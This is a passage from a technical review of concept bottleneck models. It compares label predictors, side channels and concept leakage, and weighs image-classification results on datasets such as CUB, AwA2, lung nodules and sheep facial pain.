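The stairwell lamp defeats a weighted sum because "lit" covers two different combinations of switch positions. Many concept benchmarks are simpler than that. In AwA2 and the usual version of CUB, every image of a species has the same concept values, so each label goes with exactly one combination. A weighted sum can handle any such dataset, provided no two species share a combination. For each species, give a weight of +1 to every concept it has and −1 to every concept it lacks, and set the constant to minus the number of concepts it has. Then

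logit = −(number of concepts that don't match the species)

The correct species gets 0, and every other species gets −1 or less.

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, fitted a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of this kind, to the true concept values in CUB and got 100% accuracy. A richer label predictor can't improve on that result. It may still help when given predicted scores, which contain errors and may leak, but that gain would not be evidence that the species depend on interactions between concepts.

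### Logic gates between concepts and labels

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of logic units between the concept scores and the weighted sum. Each unit receives two concept scores and computes 16 logical operations on them, such as AND, OR and IMPLIES, in a soft form that works on scores between 0 and 1. For scores a and b, exclusive-or becomes a + b − 2ab, the same expression that solved the stairwell example. Training sets a weight for each operation, and the unit passes on the largest weighted result. Vemuri and colleagues found that random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs, so they used random ones.

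They compared this with a plain weighted sum and a small neural network on CUB, AwA2 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Label predictor | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 75.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| Small neural network | 72.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
| Logic units, 16 operations | 81.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |
| Logic units, 8 simplest operations | 63.3 | 86.4 | 59.5 |

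The logic units gain 5.9, 1.2 and 13.1 points over the weighted sum. The comparison does not include an unconstrained model, so the accuracy still lost to the bottleneck is unknown.

Interactions between concepts are a poor explanation for these gains. The annotations for AwA2 and CIFAR-100 are the same for every image in a class, so a weighted sum of the true values would be enough to predict the class. On CIFAR-100, the small neural network recovers 9.6 of the 13.1 points without any logic. On CUB, it does worse than the weighted sum, although it can also represent interactions. Extra size doesn't explain the gains either, because the logic models have fewer parameters than the additive ones.

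Better training is a more likely explanation, at least in part. Vemuri and colleagues attached a second, logic-based label predictor to an additive bottleneck they had already trained, then fine-tuned the whole model. Accuracy rose to 79.2% on CUB and 65.9% on CIFAR-100. They point out that the encoder receives gradients from both label predictors during fine-tuning. But the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from training for longer.

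In the test with eight operations, Vemuri and colleagues kept the simple operations, including those that pass on a single concept unchanged, and removed exclusive-or and other complex ones. They took the lower accuracy as a sign that diverse operations matter. But on CUB the reduced model falls 12 points below the plain weighted sum, even though it can pass on the same concept scores, so something other than the missing operations must be lowering its accuracy. Perhaps the random pairs leave out useful concepts, or the layer is hard to train.

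A non-linear label predictor may also be better at extracting leaked information. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that an expressive enough classifier can approximately recover the features from the concept scores and then predict the label without using what the concepts mean. Vemuri and colleagues train concept and label prediction jointly, so their concept scores could leak information in this way.

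Logic units work as intended on data whose classes are defined by logical rules. In CLEVR-Logic, a set of computer-generated scenes, a class might consist of all images with a sphere or a cone but not both. The logic model recovered the correct rule in all three cases compared and made no errors, while an earlier model that builds rules only from AND, OR and NOT had error rates of 0.4 to 1.7%. On SUN, a collection of photographs with more than 500 scene categories, the logic units tied with a weighted sum at about 85% accuracy.

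### One formula or several

De Santis and colleagues fitted the label predictor to true concept values and rounded yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1, which leaves little room for leakage through the scores. They varied the type of formula and the number of formulas, or experts, that a selector network could choose from. Their unconstrained model is a small network on the same frozen encoder.

They also made the concept lists for two datasets incomplete. They cut AwA2 from 85 concepts to 9, such as "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce", and kept only seven kinds of attribute for CUB, such as bill shape and breast colour. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

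| Dataset | Unconstrained | One weighted sum | One small network | Two weighted sums | Two small networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, all concepts | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 97.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| CUB, all concepts | 81.7 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 75.5 |
| CUB, incomplete | 81.3 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 85.5 | 85.8 |

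Replacing a single weighted sum with a single network changes accuracy by −0.1 to 1.8 points. Adding a second weighted sum raises accuracy by 23 points on AwA2 with nine concepts and by 14 points on the incomplete version of CUB.

That large gain can't come from better use of the nine concepts. With one expert, a weighted sum, a small network, a symbolic expression and a set of logical rules all score between 74.1% and 74.5%, which is presumably about as much as the nine concepts allow. The selector, though, reads the encoder's features. If two animals have the same nine concept values, no formula can use those values to distinguish them, but the selector can send pictures of one to the first formula and pictures of the other to the second. One yes-or-no choice per image is enough to separate any such pair. Moving from two weighted sums to five adds nothing on this dataset, so few sets of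 concept values can be shared by more than two common animals.

De Santis and colleagues describe the experts as compensating for incomplete concepts, and they acknowledge that the selector is a black box. Its choice is sometimes easy to interpret. In one task, the model has to give the result of an arithmetic operation from an image of two handwritten digits with a sign between them, and the concepts cover the digits but not the sign. The selector picks a formula, so a person can see whether the model multiplied or added. The learned formulas were exactly right for multiplication, division and addition, and close for subtraction (the first digit minus 0.83 times the second). A choice between two long lists of weights for 50 animals can't be interpreted in this way.

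On CUB with all its concepts, a single weighted sum is 13.1 points less accurate than the unconstrained model, even though the true concepts identify every species. The gap probably comes from errors in the predicted concepts, since the label predictor was trained on true concept values.

Some formulas lose much more accuracy than a weighted sum when concepts are wrong. One model in the comparison describes each class by rules of the form "this concept and that one and not a third". With 112 bird concepts it scored about 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species, because a single wrong concept makes a rule fail. With the incomplete list it scored 53.5%, about the same as a weighted sum.

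The form of the label predictor matters most when the true rule is not a weighted sum. In another task, the model predicts the horizontal position of a pendulum's ball from a picture. The position is 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is the pendulum's angle and one of the concepts. De Santis and colleagues restricted which operations the label predictor's formula could use and measured the average error.

| Allowed operations | Average error |
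|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 3.80 |
| The same, plus multiplication | 2.12 |
| The same, plus sine, powers and others | 0.46 |
| Small neural network | 0.46 |

The concepts are the same in every row, so the improvement comes from the form of the label predictor. The learned formula is also easy to read because it almost exactly matches the true one.

### Giving each concept more numbers

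Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared concept embeddings with two controls of the same width. Concept embeddings mix two vectors per concept in proportion to the concept's predicted probability. One control is a hybrid, with unlabelled units beside the concept scores. The other has the same layers but no concept loss, so it serves as the unconstrained model. All three models use a weighted sum as the label predictor.

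Three of the tasks are synthetic, and the rules that generate their data determine how accurate a model can be from the true concepts alone:

- In the first, the label is the exclusive-or of two concepts, so the ceiling is 100%.
- In the second, called Trigonometry, three concepts record whether three hidden numbers are positive, and the label records whether the first two add up to more than zero. When those two numbers have the same sign, the concepts settle the answer. Otherwise it is a coin toss, so the ceiling is 75%.
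- In the third, called Dot, two arrows point in random directions. Each concept records which side of a fixed line an arrow points to, and the label records whether the arrows are less than 90° apart. Arrows on the same side are within 90° of each other three times in four, and arrows on opposite sides one time in four, so the ceiling is again 75%.

The fourth task is CUB, and the fifth uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the CelebA task, eight facial attributes define 256 classes, but the model gets annotations for only six of the attributes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

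| Task | Ceiling | Additive, hard scores | Additive, soft scores | Hybrid | Embeddings | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 100 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Trigonometry | 75 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Dot | 75 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| CUB | 100 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 73.4 |
| CelebA | – | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 26.8 |

On the synthetic exclusive-or task, as with the stairwell lamp, a better label predictor alone could have closed the gap. On Trigonometry, also synthetic, the additive model with soft scores matches the unconstrained model and exceeds the ceiling by 23 points, so its scores must encode the size of the hidden numbers as well as their sign. This leakage requires neither extra width nor a richer label predictor.

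Dot has both problems. The best rule based on the concepts checks whether the arrows are on the same side, which a weighted sum can't compute. Embeddings gain 49 points over the additive model with soft scores. A better label predictor using the true concepts could have gained about 27 of those points, reaching the 75% ceiling. The other 22 require information that the concepts don't contain.

Hybrid models match embedding models on all three synthetic tasks and on CelebA, so the mixing formula isn't needed for these gains. On CelebA, both beat the unconstrained model by 3 to 4 points, probably because the annotations give the encoder extra information to learn from.

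On CUB, embeddings beat the hybrid, 77.1% to 70.7%, but the hybrid's results varied widely between runs, with a 95% interval of 64.3% to 77.7%. The embeddings' advantage over the unconstrained model is better supported, because those two intervals don't overlap. The soft additive model is only 0.4 points behind the unconstrained one, so the bottleneck left little lost accuracy to recover on this task.

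Wider features help more when concept labels are scarce. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with random subsets of the 112 concepts. As the subsets shrank, accuracy fell sharply for additive bottlenecks but only mildly for embeddings and hybrids. With 28 concepts, the embeddings reached 76.8% and the hybrid 77.2%. Embeddings needed roughly 8 to 16 numbers per concept to perform well, and larger ones helped little. These results favor embeddings over a narrow bottleneck, but a hybrid is just as accurate. The reasons to prefer embeddings to hybrids are therefore how they respond to corrections and how well their vectors represent the concepts.

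### Adding a side channel

A side channel can be a fallback for cases where the concepts don't determine the label, or it can take over the whole prediction. Researchers can't tell which is happening from accuracy alone, so they have looked for other signs.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their post-hoc bottleneck with and without its side channel on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two versions usually agreed when the plain bottleneck was confident and disagreed mostly when it was unsure, which is also when it was most often wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that the side channel changes predictions only when necessary. The pattern fits that conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because any small change to the logits, even random noise, would flip close decisions first.

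Opsahl and Antun designed their hybrids for accuracy and did not claim that they were interpretable. The simplest hybrids use a skip connection to carry features past the concept layer, then either add them to the features computed from the concepts or concatenate the two. They tested these models on CUB and on ConceptShapes, a synthetic dataset in which the label is a pair of shapes, such as a triangle and a hexagon. Its concepts, such as colour, size and stripes, don't directly describe shape but are correlated with the label. The hybrids were generally more accurate than both an ordinary network and a standard bottleneck, especially with few training images.

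Three further results suggest that the hybrids' accuracy depends little on good concepts. When Opsahl and Antun made the concepts in ConceptShapes uninformative, the hybrids did no worse than an ordinary network. When they rounded the concept scores for CUB to 0 or 1, the standard bottleneck lost a lot of accuracy and the hybrids hardly changed. On CUB, every model got 15 or more concepts wrong for about half of the images, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing. This robustness is welcome to someone who only wants accuracy, but it means that someone who wants to explain a prediction through its concepts can't tell from the model's accuracy whether those concepts are wrong or irrelevant.

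### A side channel that training restrains

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* presents CREAM, a model designed to rely mainly on its concepts and less on its side channel. An expert draws a graph of which concepts may influence which other concepts and labels, and the model removes every other connection. For example, the "shoes" score can't affect whether the model predicts "pullover". The side channel supplies one number per label. During training, the model randomly switches off the whole side channel for a chosen share of the time, so that it learns to predict the label from the concepts alone.

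The main test uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One version has eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes", which can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover. Another adds three concepts about seasons to make the set complete. The CelebA task here is to tell whether a person is smiling. All models share the same frozen encoder, and the table gives accuracy in per cent.

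| Dataset | Unconstrained | Ordinary soft bottleneck | CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 concepts | 92.7 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 11 concepts | 92.7 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| CUB | 74.9 | 62.0 | 72.9 |
| CelebA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

CREAM stays within 2 points of the unconstrained model on every dataset. Its lead on CelebA is smaller than the variation between its own runs.

The first row gives the best argument for side channels. A classifier that knows the true values of the eight concepts is right only 60% of the time. The ordinary bottleneck reaches 91.1% without a side channel, so about 31 points of its accuracy come from leakage. CREAM without its side channel scores 57.4%, in line with what the concepts allow. Both full models therefore use much information from outside the concepts. In the ordinary bottleneck, this information is hidden in scores labelled "tops" and "shoes",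 while CREAM passes it through a separate path that a user can switch off.

In CREAM, the restricted connections from concepts to labels prevent most of the leakage. Removing that restriction, while keeping the one between concepts and scoring each concept independently, brought accuracy without the side channel back up to 90.3%.

Opsahl and Antun also show that leaving out a side channel doesn't guarantee that the label depends on the visible concepts. They tried to make tiny changes to images that would change a standard bottleneck's label without changing any of its yes-or-no concept predictions. This worked on 57% of the bird images they attacked, and on 36% and 27% of the images in two versions of ConceptShapes.

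When a concept list is incomplete, a model without an open side channel often has a hidden one or loses a lot of accuracy. With an open side channel, however, the label predictor may stop using the concepts even where they would be enough. CREAM's developers try to rule this out by measuring the concepts' share of the model's predictive power, and they look for a share above one half. Switching the side channel off more often during training raises this share.

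The measure is based on Shapley values, which divide credit between contributors. With two contributors, each one's credit is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to the other. Using accuracy for simplicity,

credit for the concepts = ½ [(concepts alone − chance) + (both − side channel alone)]

Suppose chance is 10%, the concepts alone reach 57% and both together reach 92%. If the side channel alone reaches 30%, the concepts get ½ (47 + 62) = 54.5 of the 82 points above chance, or 66%. If it reaches 90% alone, they get ½ (47 + 2) = 24.5 points, or 30%. The measure therefore gives the concepts less credit when the side channel alone is nearly as accurate as the full model. But in both cases, accuracy falls by 35 points when the side channel is turned off. A share above one half doesn't mean that the concepts are enough to explain most individual predictions.

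CREAM's results illustrate this. On the incomplete data, it stayed about as accurate as the unconstrained model even when the side channel was off almost all the time during training. The concepts can't have become more informative, so the side channel must still have supplied about 30 points of accuracy.

The CUB result needs similar caution. CREAM predicts 86.9% of the bird concepts correctly, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary bottleneck, but two other bottleneck models in the same comparison reach 90.3% and 95.2%. CREAM's developers suggest that their graph may not reflect the true relationships between the bird concepts, and that the side channel makes up for this. If so, the side channel is compensating for wrong concept predictions as well as for concepts missing from the list, and a user who reads the concepts would get a misleading explanation of a correct answer.

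CREAM's design is also close to the case that Debot and Marra warn about, in which a side-channel unit encodes the label. A simple safeguard is to report accuracy with the side channel on and with it off. For clothing with eight concepts, accuracy would be about 92% with it on and 57% with it off.

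## Image models with and without a concept bottleneck

Most comparisons of the same encoder with and without a concept layer use images, and their results range from large losses in accuracy to small gains. The results vary partly because the encoders and data differ, and partly because some models let the concept scores adapt to the label more freely than others.

### Knees and birds in 2020

Koh and colleagues published the first of these comparisons to use modern networks. The label on knee x-rays is an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, so they measured the root mean square error (the typical error, in grades). On CUB, they counted the images assigned to the wrong species.

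| Model | Knees, error in grades | Birds, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Unconstrained, with a narrow layer | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Unconstrained, without it | 0.443 | 17.3 |
| Unconstrained, concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2 |

Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models comparable to ordinary networks. For the birds, this is a fair description of the joint model but overstates the performance of the other two, which trail ordinary networks by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The joint model also had the advantage of passing on raw scores. When Koh and colleagues applied the logistic function to those scores, the model's error rose to 22.4%. They suspect that the function makes training harder, which is consistent with the weak gradients that confident scores pass back through it.

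The bottleneck models have lower error on the knee data, but much of the gain seems to come from the annotations. The unconstrained network that learned the findings as a side task has an error of 0.425, which differs from the bottleneck's 0.418 by no more than the variation between runs. The knee data also favour bottlenecks because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade.

Koh and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which a bottleneck should do well. The k concepts are weighted sums of d input values plus noise, the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise, and both models use linear regression. With plenty of training data, the bottleneck's excess error (its error beyond the unavoidable noise), divided by the unconstrained model's, is at most

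((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and a label variance ten times the concept variance, the ratio is 0.1. If the concepts are the noisier ones by the same factor, it is 0.91. It can't exceed 1 while k is no larger than d, because the analysis assumes that the concepts settle the label apart from noise. The knee results look like this case. With a quarter of the training data, the sequential bottleneck matched the unconstrained model trained on all of it. On the birds, only the joint model had a slight edge when data were scarce.

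A bottleneck's cost in accuracy also depends on the test images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The unconstrained model misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%. Many species share each concept, so a model is less likely to confuse a concept with one background. This was a toy experiment, and they don't expect every concept list to protect against changes in background.

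### Lung nodules and three encoders

*Certified, Not Explained*, by Parveen and Zia, compares several encoders on one task, judging whether a nodule (a small spot on a lung scan) is malignant. Radiologists rated each nodule on several scales, and six of these ratings, including spikiness and roundness, serve as concepts. The label is whether the radiologists' average malignancy rating is high or low, so it records expert opinion, not a biopsy result.

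The data cover 764 nodules from 348 patients. Parveen and Zia split the patients into five groups, tested on each group after training on the other four, and repeated this with three random seeds. Every bottleneck model is trained sequentially and predicts the label from a weighted sum of the six predicted scores.

The three encoders are a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image; a vision transformer, in which each image patch can use information from every other patch; and Mamba, which processes the patches in order and keeps a running summary. The table gives AUROC and the correlation between predicted concepts and the radiologists' ratings.

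| Encoder | Unconstrained | Bottleneck | Cost | Concept correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.9079 | 0.8454 | 0.0625 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | 0.8760 | 0.8725 | 0.0035 | 0.51 |
| Mamba | 0.8692 | 0.8428 | 0.0264 | 0.41 |
| Mamba with gates | – | 0.8425 | 0.0267 | 0.40 |

The bottleneck made the convolutional network 0.058 to 0.066 worse with every seed. The transformer's average drop was small, but its results varied widely between seeds. Its bottleneck version was 0.028 better than the unconstrained model with one seed, and 0.013 and 0.026 worse with the other two. Those results are compatible with no drop in performance, but also with one as large as Mamba's.

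A likely reason for the difference between the first two encoders is that the convolutional network detects something the six ratings leave out. Concept quality doesn't explain the difference, because both encoders' concept scores match the radiologists' ratings equally well. When Parveen and Zia gave the gated model's label predictor the radiologists' own ratings, its AUROC averaged 0.890, which only the unconstrained convolutional network exceeds. That figure is only a rough estimate of the best AUROC the six ratings allow, because the label predictor had learned from predicted scores. Calcification, a common sign that a nodule is benign, is missing from the concept list because the radiologists recorded it in categories, not on an ordered scale.

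Parveen and Zia set a pass criterion for each test before running it, and they report the failures. They expected the bottleneck to lower Mamba's score by at most 0.01 to 0.02, and by less than it lowered the other encoders' scores. Mamba's score fell by more than that, and its drop was in the middle among the encoders. Parveen and Zia also discarded their separate test set after checking it three times during development, so all the results come from cross-validation. The cross-validation pool includes nodules they had used to choose some settings, so the scores are slightly inflated for every model.

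All these networks are small. The bottleneck versions have roughly 500,000 to 700,000 parameters, and the transformer has only two layers. The ranking of encoders may not hold for the large pretrained versions that most recent bottlenecks use.

### Gates that select image patches

The gates in the lung study act before the concepts. The model cuts each scan into 64 patches and computes a value s for each patch from its features. The gate is then

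g = min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(s) − 0.1))

A patch's gate is 0.5 at s = 0 and fully open at s = 3. Below about s = −2.4 it is exactly zero, which a plain logistic gate never reaches. The trained model closes the gates on about two thirds of the patches. It computes the six concept scores from the remaining patches and takes a weighted sum of them, so it is still an additive bottleneck. The model differs from ShifaMind, where the gates scale the features that go straight to the label predictor.

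The tie between 0.8425 and 0.8428 therefore shows that a model can ignore most of the image without losing accuracy, but it is weak evidence on whether multiplying concept features helps. The gated model was also trained with the radiologists' outlines of the nodule for half of the training patients, and was penalised for closing patches inside them. Without the outlines, its AUROC fell to 0.8041, well below that of the ungated bottleneck, which was trained without any outlines.

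The outlines also seem to determine where the gates open. Parveen and Zia retrained the gated model with shuffled concept and malignancy labels but kept the real outlines. Its predictions dropped to chance, but its gate maps still correlated with the original ones at 0.993, about the same as the 0.992 between two normally trained models. The gates had learned to find the nodule, so their maps don't explain why the model calls it malignant.

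The patch gates provide one guarantee that ShifaMind's gates lack. As long as the gates stay fixed, replacing the closed patches with noise does not change the output at all, and this held in all 15 trained models. But the gates depend on the image. In an earlier version, Parveen and Zia blanked out the closed patches and let the model recompute its gates, and every closed patch reopened.

An open gate can also be misleading. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, built a model that grades pain from photographs of sheep's faces. One version adds clinical descriptions, such as "ears rotated backward", to the image features through a gate:

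z = h + γ ⊙ u

Here h holds the appearance of one part of the face, u is a blend of the text descriptions and γ is the gate. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed a description, the label's logit changed by only about 0.0001, even though the gate's average of 0.41 after training suggested that the model was using the descriptions. The blend was nearly the same for every photograph, so leaving the gate open did no harm but gave the label predictor almost no information.

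### Eight numbers for a sheep's face

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then replaced this design with a concept bottleneck. Its label predictor receives eight scores, one for each possible state of the ears, eyes and nose, such as "eye partly closed". The data are small and lopsided, with 334 photographs of sheep in no pain, 126 in moderate pain and 24 in severe pain. Answering "no pain" every time would be right 69% of the time, so the main measure is Cohen's kappa:

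κ = (accuracy − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The bottleneck model reached a kappa of 0.524, compared with 0.609 for an ordinary network on the same image encoder. A model that always answers "no pain" gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect model gets 1. Accuracy differed by only 2.7 points, at 80.4% for the bottleneck model and 83.1% for the ordinary network.

The 0.085 difference in kappa doesn't measure the effect of the bottleneck alone, because the bottleneck model also mixes each part of the face with the others before scoring it, and the ordinary network does not. Two of the study's ablations allow closer comparisons.

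| | Unconstrained | Bottleneck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mixing | 0.595 | 0.524 | 0.071 |
| Without mixing | 0.609 | 0.446 | 0.163 |

Without mixing, the ear score depends only on the ears, and the bottleneck lowers pain-grading accuracy by more than twice as much. Mixing lets the ear score reflect the whole face, which improves pain grading but lowers concept accuracy from 91.1% to 80.1%. Some of the accuracy the bottleneck keeps with mixing therefore comes from scores that also reflect other parts of the face. The standard deviations across the five test folds are between 0.05 and 0.09, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

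In another ablation, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed the concept loss but kept the eight-number layer. Kappa barely changed (0.528), while concept accuracy fell to 10.9%. This suggests that the bottleneck reduces accuracy because it compresses the face into eight numbers, not because those numbers are trained to match the annotations.

Rare concepts cause a further problem. The nose state that indicates the most severe pain occurs only once in the dataset. In 12 test photographs that Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán inspected, the model assigned this state to 6 of the 11 noses and treated it as evidence of no pain. The score was responding to some other visual cue that was common in healthy sheep. Pooled concept accuracy is a poor guide here too. It is 80.1%, lower than the 86.9% that always naming the most common state would achieve, although the model finds most of the rarer signs of pain several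 times more often than their frequency would predict.

### Large frozen encoders

Recent image bottlenecks with large frozen encoders usually don't use human annotation. A language model generates thousands of phrases, and a model that matches images with text scores how well each phrase fits each image. Those scores are the training targets for the concept layer.

On 100 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50 encoder, the non-linear bottleneck of Tapli and colleagues is 9.0 points less accurate than a linear probe, or 5.8 points when it is also trained to imitate the probe. With a linear concept layer, the gap shrinks to 3.3 points without imitation and 0.9 with it. However, the linear version's accuracy barely depends on whether the concepts are sensible, so its smaller gap is not much of an achievement.

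Tapli and colleagues also tried four encoders with four image–text models that supplied the concept targets. The table shows how many points the imitating, non-linear bottleneck falls short of the probe.

| Encoder | Probe, % | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Franca | 94.10 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
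| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

The gap averages 3.3 points for ResNet-50, the weakest encoder, and 1.7 for the Perception Encoder, the strongest. Relative to the probe's error rate, though, the gap is larger for the Perception Encoder. The probe misclassifies 8.7% of images on ResNet-50, and the bottleneck increases errors by about 38%. On the Perception Encoder, the probe misclassifies 3.4%, and the bottleneck increases errors by about 50%.

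Tapli and colleagues conclude that the encoder matters more than the image–text model. This is true of accuracy but not of the gap, which averages 0.8 points with SigLIP and 4.5 with SAIL. The reason isn't clear, but SAIL's targets may carry more concept meaning and so be harder to predict from another encoder's features. SAIL is the only one of the four image–text models whose scores clearly separate relevant phrases from Roman law terms, according to a measure that Tapli and colleagues propose. FLAIR doesn't fit this explanation, because it separates the phrases poorly but still has large gaps. Tapli and colleagues used SAIL to check that their non-linear model needs sensible concepts, so the check doesn't cover the combinations with the smallest gaps.

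### Bottlenecks that match or beat their reference

*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine bottleneck methods with a linear probe on 11 image datasets, all using the same CLIP encoder. Five of the nine methods were less accurate than the probe on every dataset. Averaged over the datasets, the methods ranged from 5.7 points less accurate than the probe to 2.2 points more accurate. The most accurate was the paper's own method, which beat the probe on all 11 datasets.

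Their concept layer and label predictor both appear to be linear. If so, together they form one linear classifier on the encoder's features, which can't represent anything the probe can't. The bottleneck's extra accuracy over the probe must then come from training. The concept targets were one source of help, because Zhao and colleagues computed them with a larger CLIP model than the encoder they were testing.

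The concept targets also depend on the class label. A training image counts as having a concept only if the image–text score is high enough and the concept is on the list for that image's class. Predicting a concept that is listed for only one class is close to predicting the class. Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed one such concept per class instead of none. Training on these targets is a legitimate way to get an accurate classifier, but the model's higher accuracy with a bottleneck than without one doesn't show that class-independent concepts would be enough.

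Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, aim for parity with far fewer concepts. They start with a frozen encoder and a "teacher", a small unconstrained network trained on its features. Their candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to re-express each image patch using a few active units out of 8,192. In each round, the method finds the images on which the bottleneck's predictions differ most from the teacher's. It then adds the unit that best explains the difference, chosen from those active in patches that strongly affect the teacher's predictions but have little effect on the bottleneck's. The label predictor is a weighted sum of the selected units.

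The table gives the number of units kept and the difference from the teacher in points of balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes. The last two columns are for a version in which each unit is either on or off.

| Dataset | Classes | Units | Difference | On/off units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (everyday objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 90 | +0.1 |
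| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 89 | +0.3 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 141 | −0.9 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 79 | −1.2 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 335 | +0.7 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 465 | −4.6 |

The on/off results are useful because on/off units can't carry hidden information in small differences between scores. Using them lowers accuracy by about half a point more on average and requires more units. So a model limited to a short list of yes-or-no features can nearly match an unconstrained network on these tasks, except on skin lesions.

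It is less certain whether those features are concepts. Before selecting units, Stammer and colleagues adjust the autoencoder so that the teacher makes the same predictions from its output. This lets the task influence what the units detect. On skin lesions, the difference from the teacher is −12.4 points without this adjustment and −2.2 with it. An automated agent names the units only after the selection, and some names are wrong. For example, one unit that the agent called a fuel nozzle seems to respond to chainsaw handles.

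The near-parity also comes partly from the procedure, which keeps adding units until the bottleneck is close to the teacher on validation data or stops improving. The number of units is therefore as informative as the remaining gap. For skin lesions, the procedure kept 447 units, almost as many as the 512 numbers the encoder outputs for each patch.

### Which patterns recur

The studies use different measures, so the performance lost to a bottleneck can't be compared across them, though their designs can. The table gives each method's average over the 11 datasets of Zhao and colleagues.

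| Task | Classes | Encoder | Concepts | Source of concept labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays | 4 grades | Retrained | 10 | Radiologists | None |
| Birds | 200 | Retrained | 112 | Crowdworkers, by species | 2.4 to 8.1 points |
| Lung nodules | 2 | Trained on the task | 6 | Radiologists | 0.004 to 0.063 AUROC |
| Sheep pain | 3 | Retrained | 8 | Annotated face parts | 0.07 to 0.16 kappa |
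| ImageNet, 100 classes | 100 | Frozen | 4,751 | Image–text models | 0.4 to 5.7 points, with imitation |
| 11 datasets | 7 to 1,000 | Frozen | 291 to 8,192 | Mostly image–text and language models | −2.2 to 5.7 points |
| Six datasets | 7 to 102 | Frozen | 34 to 447 | Units learned without labels | −1.1 to 2.2 points |

Models tend to lose the least accuracy when the task label, or a model trained on it, can influence the concept scores. Several otherwise different studies show this pattern. Joint training beats sequential training on the bird images, class-dependent targets beat the probe, and adjusting the autoencoder to its teacher removes most of the gap on skin lesions. A measurable loss of accuracy is more common when people supply the concept labels and the task label can't influence the scores. The knee images are an exception, probably because the findings define the grade, and the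 lung transformer may be another.

Guidance from an unconstrained model also helped in two studies. In one, imitating the probe recovered about a third of the gap on 100 ImageNet classes and an eighth on Places365. In the other, by Stammer and colleagues, the teacher guides the selection. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent.

The number of concepts is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a bottleneck loses. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, one method lost 5.7 points with 2,048 concepts and another lost 0.4 with an average of 732. The number of classes is hardly a better predictor. Averaged over the nine methods, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 3.6 on seven kinds of skin lesion and 1.7 on 102 kinds of flower. Skin lesions were also the hardest case for Stammer and colleagues, which suggests that automatically found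 concepts suit everyday photographs better than specialised medical images.

In the two studies that varied the encoder, its strength affected the accuracy gap between models with and without a bottleneck, but in opposite directions. The strongest encoder had the smallest average gap on the 100 ImageNet classes, whereas on lung nodules the network that was most accurate without a bottleneck lost the most accuracy with one. A stronger encoder might produce better concept scores, but it might also find more information that the concepts leave out. Which effect is larger probably depends on the concept list.

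Other findings each rest on a single study. A bottleneck made a model more robust only in Koh and colleagues' test on birds with shuffled backgrounds. The sheep study is the only one to show the loss of accuracy more than doubling when each score has to describe its own part of the face. Gated and ungated bottlenecks tied in a study of 764 lung nodules, where the gates select image patches. None of these image studies tests gates like ShifaMind's.

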